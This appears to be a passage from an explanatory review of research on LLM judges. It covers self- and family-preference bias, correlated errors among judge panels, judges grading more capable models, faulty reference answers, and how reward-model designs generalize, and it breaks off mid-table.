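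A judge that is lenient towards a related model's failures doesn't always give that model a higher overall score. GPT-5 wrongly passed responses that failed medical requirements 1.4 times as often when they came from gpt-oss-120b, a related model, as when they came from unrelated models. Yet its overall score for gpt-oss-120b was 1.5 points too low, after adjusting for GPT-5's general strictness. This can happen when a judge also rejects more of the related model's successes.

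### How a few points change a ranking

Suppose four chat models have true win rates of 54%, 53%, 51% and 50% against the same baseline, and only the last is related to the judge. If the judge adds 6.7 points to that model's win rate, it moves from last place to first with 56.7%.

Models on real leaderboards can score this close together. Awuni and colleagues looked at the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge. Eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models were smaller than 6.7 points, and the median gap was 1.09. The researchers didn't rerun the leaderboard, so the family effect there may be larger or smaller than the one they measured on their panel.

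Scores can be even closer when most answers are good. In *Play Favorites*, most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias.

The HealthBench results of Pombal and colleagues show an extreme case. The first column below gives scores from a majority vote of five judges from different families. The second applies the errors of a single small judge, Gemma 3 4B, after removing its general leniency.

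| Model | Panel's score | Gemma 3 4B's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 58.6 |

GPT-5 falls from first place to fourth, and the small judge rates itself level with GPT-5. Family preference can't fully explain this, because the judge also overrates gpt-oss-120b. The larger Gemma 3 27B doesn't overrate itself, so judges in the same family don't necessarily share the same bias.

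### Similar mistakes

Two models can be alike without sharing a developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity by how often two models give the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 81.3% of questions: 81% where both are right and 0.3% where both pick the same wrong option. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (90 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or 0.46. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

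Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. After adjustment for the models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

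A judge can favour models similar to itself without preferring them, although Goel and colleagues compare this bias to that of job interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge without an answer key may solve the question itself and accept any answer that matches its own. Its score for a model is then how often the two agree.

An example shows how much a dissimilar system can lose this way. Suppose a judge would get 70 of 100 questions right and accepts only answers that match its own:

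| | Similar model | Dissimilar model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 75 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 62 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 20 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 82 | 65 |

The dissimilar model is 10 points more accurate, but the judge scores it 17 points lower. It loses credit for 15 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong, while the similar model gains credit for 20 mistakes it shares with the judge.

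Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied the same problem as it affects people who use a judge to filter solutions. They had 21 models check their own solutions, those of related models and those of models from other families on nine benchmarks that included math, Sudoku and general knowledge. They measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the solutions the judge accepts minus the accuracy of all solutions.

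For example, suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 9 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked solutions from related models, and largest when they checked solutions from unrelated models. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models.

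This comparison doesn't isolate favouritism, because a strong model's own errors come from the problems it finds hardest, while a weaker, unrelated model also fails easy ones. Any judge also has less room to improve a strong solver's accuracy. Some of the models treated as unrelated were in fact related, since DeepSeek's models of this size are Qwen and Llama models trained further on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

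Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the text of the models' solutions was. Even among models from different families, judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Similarity may therefore be a better guide than the family name for choosing a judge.

### Related through training data

Many developers train new models partly on answers written by an older one. If the older model or a relative of it then judges the new model, the new model may score higher because it has learned the older model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

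In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from versions with no earlier chat training. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged these "students" against each other.

The leakage score compares two judges on two students. If one judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the first judge's rate is 20% above that average. The score averages this percentage across the two students.

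| The two judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large in both pairs that included Gemini and nearly absent in the third, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. But the score measures only whether two judges disagree in favour of their own students. If GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had similar preferences, they could both overrate both students and still get a score of zero. Both judges could then rank a model trained without data from either of them below both students.

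Judges favoured their student models more when the judge's answers made up a larger share of the students' training data, and this bias tended to be strongest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting. The judges also had trouble recognizing their students' writing, so a judge apparently doesn't need to identify a text's origin to favour it.

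It is hard to check whether a new system is related to the judge. A model from an unrelated company may have learned from the judge's outputs, and most developers don't publish their training data.

### Judges from several families

A common remedy is to combine judges from several developers. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after finding that panels of smaller, diverse models did better than a single large judge on six datasets.

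A panel of judges can reduce a strong bias in one member. Pombal and colleagues recomputed their self-preference ratios with a majority vote of five judges from different families. On programming problems, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20 to 4.2, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On the instruction-following benchmark, none of the changes was clearly larger than chance would produce.

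The paper's regression doesn't support its claim that the improvement comes mainly from accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, from family diversity. The regression's outcome is the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of the panel's vote, and more accurate members had more self-preference.

A mixed panel also mainly protects systems that have a relative on it. Suppose four judges from different families each add 6.7 points to their own relative's score and are otherwise fair. Averaging their scores gives each relative about 1.7 extra points. This treats the four relatives equally, but an equally good system from a fifth family still scores about 1.7 points lower.

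A panel also does not help when all its judges share a bias. For example, Han and Kim's five judges all underrated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems, so a panel of them would have done so too.

The choice of panel can change results. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of outcomes changed. Not all of these changes come from family preference, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

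Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a mixed panel contains. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of effective votes is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the figure would stay below 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

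The panel was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagreed on many of the items, but even on those where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all four datasets:

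| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task, different sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (which explanation is more plausible?) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (which chat response is better?) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because nobody can identify the best judge without ground-truth labels. A panel is still safer than a judge chosen at random.

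Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different families, with the highest, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.9, as did asking the judges to reason step by step.

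This problem may be growing as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They didn't establish why, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, a panel of today's best models would be more accurate than an older panel, but its judges' votes would be less independent. Every judge on the panel could then mark down a new system whose correct answers differ from the usual ones.

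## Can a judge grade a model more capable than itself?

A judge usually accepts a stronger model's correct answers, but it also accepts many of that model's wrong ones.

A judge can sometimes grade a more capable model because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes a moment. Most answers can't be checked this way, so the judge has to work through the problem, which it may not be able to do.

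### Stronger generators' errors are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and grade one another's solutions. The models ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o. There were 2,347 problems in math, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning in ordinary language. Each judge saw a problem and one solution, without a reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before marking the solution correct or incorrect.

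Two rates describe such a judge:

true positive rate = share of correct solutions that the judge accepts

true negative rate = share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects

A judge that accepts every answer accepts 100% of the correct ones and rejects 0% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 50%, the same as for guessing.

Weak generators fail many easy problems that strong ones solve, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and the true positive rate only on problems that every generator had solved at least once in those attempts.

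Judges usually accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and close to 100% of those from the strongest generators. The share of wrong solutions they rejected fell sharply as generators got stronger. On math, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every judge, including judges that solved problems better than the generators they graded.

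This makes a judge much less useful as a filter. Suppose a weak generator is right half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted solutions raises accuracy from 50% to 74%. Suppose instead that a strong generator is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions and rejects 17% of its wrong ones. Filtering then raises accuracy only from 80% to 82%.

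A more capable judge didn't solve this. GPT-4o was a better filter than Qwen2.5 7B for weak generators, but its advantage shrank as the generators improved, because both judges missed more errors. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, though their decline seems to have been milder.

A model that is worse at solving a problem isn't always worse at judging it. On one group of hard math problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, yet both reached around 70% balanced accuracy as judges. But on problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were consistently better judges.

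### Mistakes that hang together

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, while a weak model is more likely to contradict itself.

For example, suppose a problem asks how many numbers satisfy x² = 4x. One solution divides both sides by x, gets x = 4 and answers "one". Another finds both 0 and 4 but answers "three". A judge can reject the second solution just by comparing its answer with the two numbers it lists. To reject the first, the judge has to detect that dividing by x assumes x isn't zero.

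In a large-scale test of the explanation, GPT-4.1 mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Such errors became less common as generators got stronger.

This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1 mini is itself an LLM judge. If judges have more trouble detecting all kinds of mistakes in a strong model's work, GPT-4.1 mini would count fewer surface errors there even if they were equally common. Having people check a few hundred solutions from each generator could rule that out.

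Whether judges rejected correct solutions depended mainly on a different factor, the problem's difficulty, because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made a mistake while solving the problem itself.

A judge that compares a solution's answer with its own can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always settles on a wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution and accepts about half of the wrong ones, those that chose the same wrong option, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues found judges that scored below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions.

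### Grading frontier mathematics

The generators in that experiment were modest by current standards. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested judges on stronger models and harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematical experts then spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct.

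GPT-5 was the best of the 29 judges, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. The table shows some of the others. Its last two columns are calculated from the two averages the paper reports for each judge.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 94.5% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97.5% | 43.7% |
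| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weaker judges approved nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials but proved it for only one input. The human experts caught this, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Finding the first wrong step in a solution was harder, and GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 70.6%. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on a version of the measure that penalizes lopsided judges, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with easier problems and weaker generators.

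The three generators also graded their own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly (its verification rate) than it had written correctly (its solve rate). Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as powerful as the models they grade.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. If s is the solve rate, then

verification rate = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × true negative rate

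A judge that approves every step has a verification rate equal to its solve rate, s, so any judge that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones will beat its solve rate. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 wrote half of its steps correctly and judged them at the rates in the table. Its verification rate would be 71%, well above its 50% solve rate, even though it would approve more than half of its own wrong steps. The comparison also pairs each judge with a generator of equal strength, so it doesn't test a weaker judge on a stronger model.

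The results on different generators partly agree with those of Zhou and colleagues. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three generators. But GPT-5 and Gemini both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, even though GPT-5 had produced more solutions that were fully correct. How hard a model's errors are to catch evidently depends on more than how often its solutions are correct.

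A less capable judge may be good enough for an overall verdict. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested cheap and frontier judges on 200 proofs that people had graded. The best cheap judges weren't measurably worse than the frontier ones at deciding whether a proof passed. The frontier judges' scores ranked the proofs more like people's grades did, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges. But with only 200 proofs, the test could easily miss a difference of several points in the pass-or-fail verdicts.

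### When the judge doesn't know the answer

*JudgeBench* compares how well models solve questions with how well they judge answers to the same questions. It contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions that the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o picked the right answer regardless of which came first in 56.6% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, using high reasoning effort, did so in 80.9%.

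The table compares how often four models solved the questions themselves with how often they picked the right answer from a pair.

| Model | All: solve | All: judge | Math: solve | Math: judge | Coding: solve | Coding: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
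| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the models were about as good at judging as at solving. But in math all four were better at judging, and the reverse was true in coding, possibly because a judge can recompute a doubtful line of algebra but has to find a bug in a plausible program without running it. There are only 42 coding pairs, and the percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a judge chooses between two answers but has to choose correctly twice.

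Judges were also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o to 44.8% on its own pairs. But the two sets contain different questions, and the ones Claude answered inconsistently were probably harder.

JudgeBench can no longer show how well the best judges grade stronger models, because those judges are now far more capable than GPT-4o, which wrote the benchmark's answers. It is still useful for comparing judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for each verdict without writing out any reasoning. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 on tasks where the verdict could be read off the text, such as whether a supplied document supports an answer. It trailed by 7 to 28 points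 on expert knowledge, code, math and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer. People reviewed 69 of the JudgeBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed with each other or with the answer key, and sided with GPT-6 in 57 cases and with JEV in one.

Giving the judge a correct answer can spare it from having to solve the question itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied this in *No Free Labels*, using 1,200 human-labeled model responses, some of them to finance questions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, an online summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them good reference answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with the human labels and reduced self-preference.

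With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers match, which a much weaker model can often do. But someone has to supply the reference, and if the judge writes it, it will contain the judge's own mistakes, like those that caused many of GPT-4o's wrong rejections. The judge also can't use a reference that gives only the final result to detect a faulty argument that reaches the same result.

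### When the answer key is wrong

Experts usually write the reference answers, and a strong enough model may be right when the experts are wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. To avoid relying on an LLM judge, the researchers rewrote the questions to have numerical answers that a program could compare.

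Their first grading marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. When they reviewed these problems with the experts who had contributed them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their work, all of Astra's answers to these problems proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. In a test this small, each faulty solution would have lowered its score by two percentage points.

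Other physics benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. On the three that draw on published exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 cases that the original grading had counted as model errors and found that the model was wrong in only four. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference answers or graders that didn't recognize a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

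On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The method accounts for part of this rise, because the auditors looked only at questions the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs, and the final test left out 86 of the original 202 questions. If the model had failed all 86, leaving them out would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The corrected score therefore depends heavily on whether the auditors were right that those questions were defective.

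A second benchmark, on condensed matter physics, provides stronger evidence. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Faulty references also distort measurements of judges. Suppose 3% of the references in a test are wrong, whether or not the generator got the question right, and a perfect judge grades answers to 1,000 questions:

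| Generator's true accuracy | Answers that are really wrong | Correct answers marked wrong | Perfect judge's measured true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 97% |
| 80% | 200 | 24 | 89% |
| 95% | 50 | about 29 | 64% |
| 99% | 10 | about 30 | 25% |

The judge makes no mistakes in any row, but it seems to get worse as the generator improves. A strong generator makes few real errors, so a large share of the answers counted as wrong are correct answers that contradict a faulty reference.

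This could account for some of the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured. They used several programs and language models to avoid marking correct answers wrong over formatting, but that wouldn't fix a wrong reference. They also kept only problems that every generator had failed at least once, which would tend to retain questions with wrong references. Wrong references probably don't explain the whole decline, since Pandit and colleagues also found a weak generator's errors easier to catch in data where people had labeled each step directly.

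The same effect makes it hard to compare the best judges. If two judges of frontier models score 90% and 92%, the second may be better, or it may agree more often with mistakes in the answer key. To find out which, someone has to check both the judge's verdict and the key in the cases where they disagree.

When a model gives the same wrong answer as the reference, checking only disagreements will miss the error. A fair audit would therefore also include a random sample of answers that matched.

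Agreement among several top models is a poor substitute for checking, because they share many errors, as Kohli's panel did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the votes of six frontier judges on RewardBench were equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised that number to 3.8.

### Tasks with and without a checker

A formal proof largely removes the problem of a weaker judge. The prover writes the argument in a language that a computer can check, and a fixed program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones. The program doesn't need to understand the idea behind the proof or be able to find a proof itself. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which came with a formal proof. People still have to check that the formal statement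 expresses the question they meant to ask, but this statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

Other checks cover less. A test suite can show that a program works on the tested inputs but may miss a bug elsewhere. A numerical answer in physics can confirm the result of a calculation, but not the argument for it or the choice of what to calculate.

There is no checker for many tasks, such as choosing a research problem, designing an experiment, giving legal advice or deciding whether an explanation is helpful. Chandra and colleagues think current agents have poor taste in research problems, but describe this as an impression they can't quantify.

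There is little evidence on how well judges grade more capable models on tasks where correctness is hard to define or check. The main experiments on generator strength use problems with definite answers or proofs that experts can grade. Zhou and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other fields where people can reliably define and check correctness, which leaves out much professional work. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on weaker models' answers kept most of their skill when grading stronger models' answers, but only on math and multiple-choice questions.

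A direct test would need verdicts more accurate than the judge's. To get them, experts could spend days instead of minutes on each output, or researchers could wait to see whether a proposed experiment worked or a forecast came true. Either would be expensive, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels needed.

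## Which ways of building a judge carry over best to new systems?

In the comparisons so far, judges that read two answers together and wrote a verdict did better on unfamiliar data than judges that scored each answer separately. Judges that scored an answer by the probability of its exact words sometimes failed when the answer was reworded.

Few of these experiments isolate the effect of new systems. Most studies of "generalization" test a judge on a second public dataset, which has new questions and often new raters as well as new systems.

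### A score or a written verdict

There are two common ways to turn a language model into a judge. One replaces its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a scoring head that converts the model's internal representation of an answer into a number. The other keeps the last layer and has the model write its verdict.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of judge on the same 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The text judge read both answers and wrote only "A" or "B". The table shows accuracy on new pairs from the same collection and on two other datasets. GRAM is their improved text judge.

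| Base model and judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, scoring head | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, text | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The scoring head was 2.5 to 3 points better on familiar data, but the plain text judge was about 6 points better on RewardBench. The difference on familiar data could be due to chance for either model alone, since that test has only 1,000 pairs, but the scoring head did better with both models.

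This experiment changed both the questions and the generators. The two judges also differed in more than their output, since only the text judge could compare the answers directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a scoring head overfits more easily, and that the text judge's longer and more varied input makes it harder to train but more general in its skill.

GRAM adds two steps to the plain text judge. First, the model practises writing pairs of responses to prompts, which requires no preference labels. Then it learns from the labels with a modified loss:

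loss = −log sigmoid(d) + ε × d

Here d measures how strongly the model favours the correct verdict over the wrong one. Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the judge towards complete certainty. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the judge is 90% confident. Adding the second term alone raised the RewardBench score by less than a point, so most of GRAM's gain of about 5 points seems to come from the practice stage or from combining the two.

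### Scores that depend on exact words

A chat model can also act as a judge without a scoring head or a written verdict. Preference training makes it more likely to write the kind of answer people prefer, so the change in an answer's probability can serve as a score:

score = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

π is the probability that the trained model writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. This is called an implicit reward model, and one with a scoring head is called explicit. Lin and colleagues were among the first to report that implicit models generalize worse.

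Razin and colleagues explain this by asking how one training step changes the score of an answer that isn't in the training data. For an explicit model whose internal representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

h_new · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

where each h is the vector that represents an answer. The new answer gains if its vector is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. These vectors largely capture meaning, so "I agree completely" should gain when training rewards "Yes, definitely".

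For an implicit model, the change in an answer's score also depends on which words the answers share. Training that makes "Yes" more likely as the first word makes other first words, such as "Absolutely", less likely. It can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

In one experiment, researchers wrote four short answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on the original answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, meaning they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

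The next table shows results with realistic data, averaged over six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
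| Math | Math pairs from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The second row keeps the questions the same and changes only the wording of the answers, which GPT-4.1 rewrote. A new generator would also word its answers differently, but it would make different mistakes too. The explicit models lost 8.7 points and the implicit models lost 4.4, so this row doesn't show that implicit models are more sensitive to rewording. However, the implicit models were already much less accurate on the original answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to wording as well, because ordinary test answers also use different words from the training answers.

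The math results support the explanation better, as the implicit models fell from 97% accuracy to chance on a second math dataset while the explicit ones improved slightly. But when trained on chat, implicit models scored 10 points higher than explicit ones on math and code, where both the questions and the generators differed from those in training. Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

They also tested judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. These behaved like explicit models. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own words, which a judge that writes a verdict doesn't do.

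Training can also make explicit reward models less sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a reward model trained with an extra loss term based on paraphrases written by Llama 3 70B. The model became more robust even to kinds of rewriting that weren't in its training, so it may cope better with new systems whose style is unfamiliar. However, this test also used altered inputs rather than outputs from new systems.

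If a model's internal representations carry over well, changing them less during training might help. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA 30B with methods that mostly read its existing representations. The best of these methods, Mass Mean Shift, finds the direction that separates the model's average internal activity on good answers from that on bad ones, then checks where a new answer lies along that direction.

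Fine-tuning was more accurate than the reading method on familiar data (94% vs. 86%). On 15 difficult shifts, the reading method gained more over a simple baseline: its gain was 12% of what the model could achieve, compared with 4% for fine-tuning. But the reading method was near or below chance on six of those shifts. The two methods gained equally on the broader set of shifts that weren't designed to expose a particular failure.

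Most of these shifts change the questions. In the shifts most similar to a change of generator, the judge is trained on poor answers and tested on better ones. In one, the judge learns to prefer programs with a single bug to programs with at least four, then judges better programs.

The baseline in these tests picks the answer that is more predictable to the untrained model. The fine-tuned reward model made the same choice as this baseline on 70% of test pairs but chose the correct answer on only 66%. A scoring head evidently doesn't prevent a judge from favouring predictable text.

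### Comparing two answers or scoring one

There is a theoretical reason to expect pairwise judges to depend less than reward models on the systems behind their training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on unlimited data learns scores that reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in that data. If the data came from a different system, the average can change, and so can the scores.

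Suppose a question has three kinds of answer, A, B and C. People prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. (Averaging over people with different tastes can produce circular preferences even if each person is consistent.) The table shows what a reward model would learn from two systems that differ only in how often they write each kind of answer.

| What the system writes | A's average win rate | B's | C's | Reward model's order |
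|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% C, 10% A, 10% B | 29% | 71% | 50% | B, C, A |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 50% | 29% | 71% | C, A, B |

Although 80% of people prefer A to B, the first reward model ranks B higher because most of its training answers were C, which B usually beats. A pairwise judge with unlimited data from either system would learn that A beats B 80% of the time.

The problem can arise whenever no single set of scores reproduces people's preferences exactly, even if those preferences aren't circular. Off-policy correction tries to repair the same problem by reweighting old labels.

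A real pairwise judge still depends on the old systems, for two reasons. First, the proof covers only answers that the old system sometimes writes, not kinds of answer that only the new system produces. Second, real training sets are finite. In the first row, only 2% of random pairs compare A with B, so a set of 10,000 pairs would contain about 200 such comparisons. A language model with little data on a comparison will rely on what it learned from other comparisons.

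Munos and colleagues acknowledge that finite data and imperfect models bring the dependence back. They expect it to be much weaker than for reward models, but they didn't test this on a new system's outputs. GRAM's results fit the argument, since its text judges compared answers directly, but those judges also gave their verdicts differently.

Pairwise judging is also less convenient, because comparing every pair among 100 drafts takes 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. GRAM can instead compare each draft with one reference answer, which takes far fewer comparisons, but then the scores depend on the choice of reference.

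### Fine-tuned or prompted

In 2024, the usual advice was to prompt the strongest general model available. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested several small fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. The figures below are the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test set | PandaLM's test set | Auto-J's test set |
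|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 |
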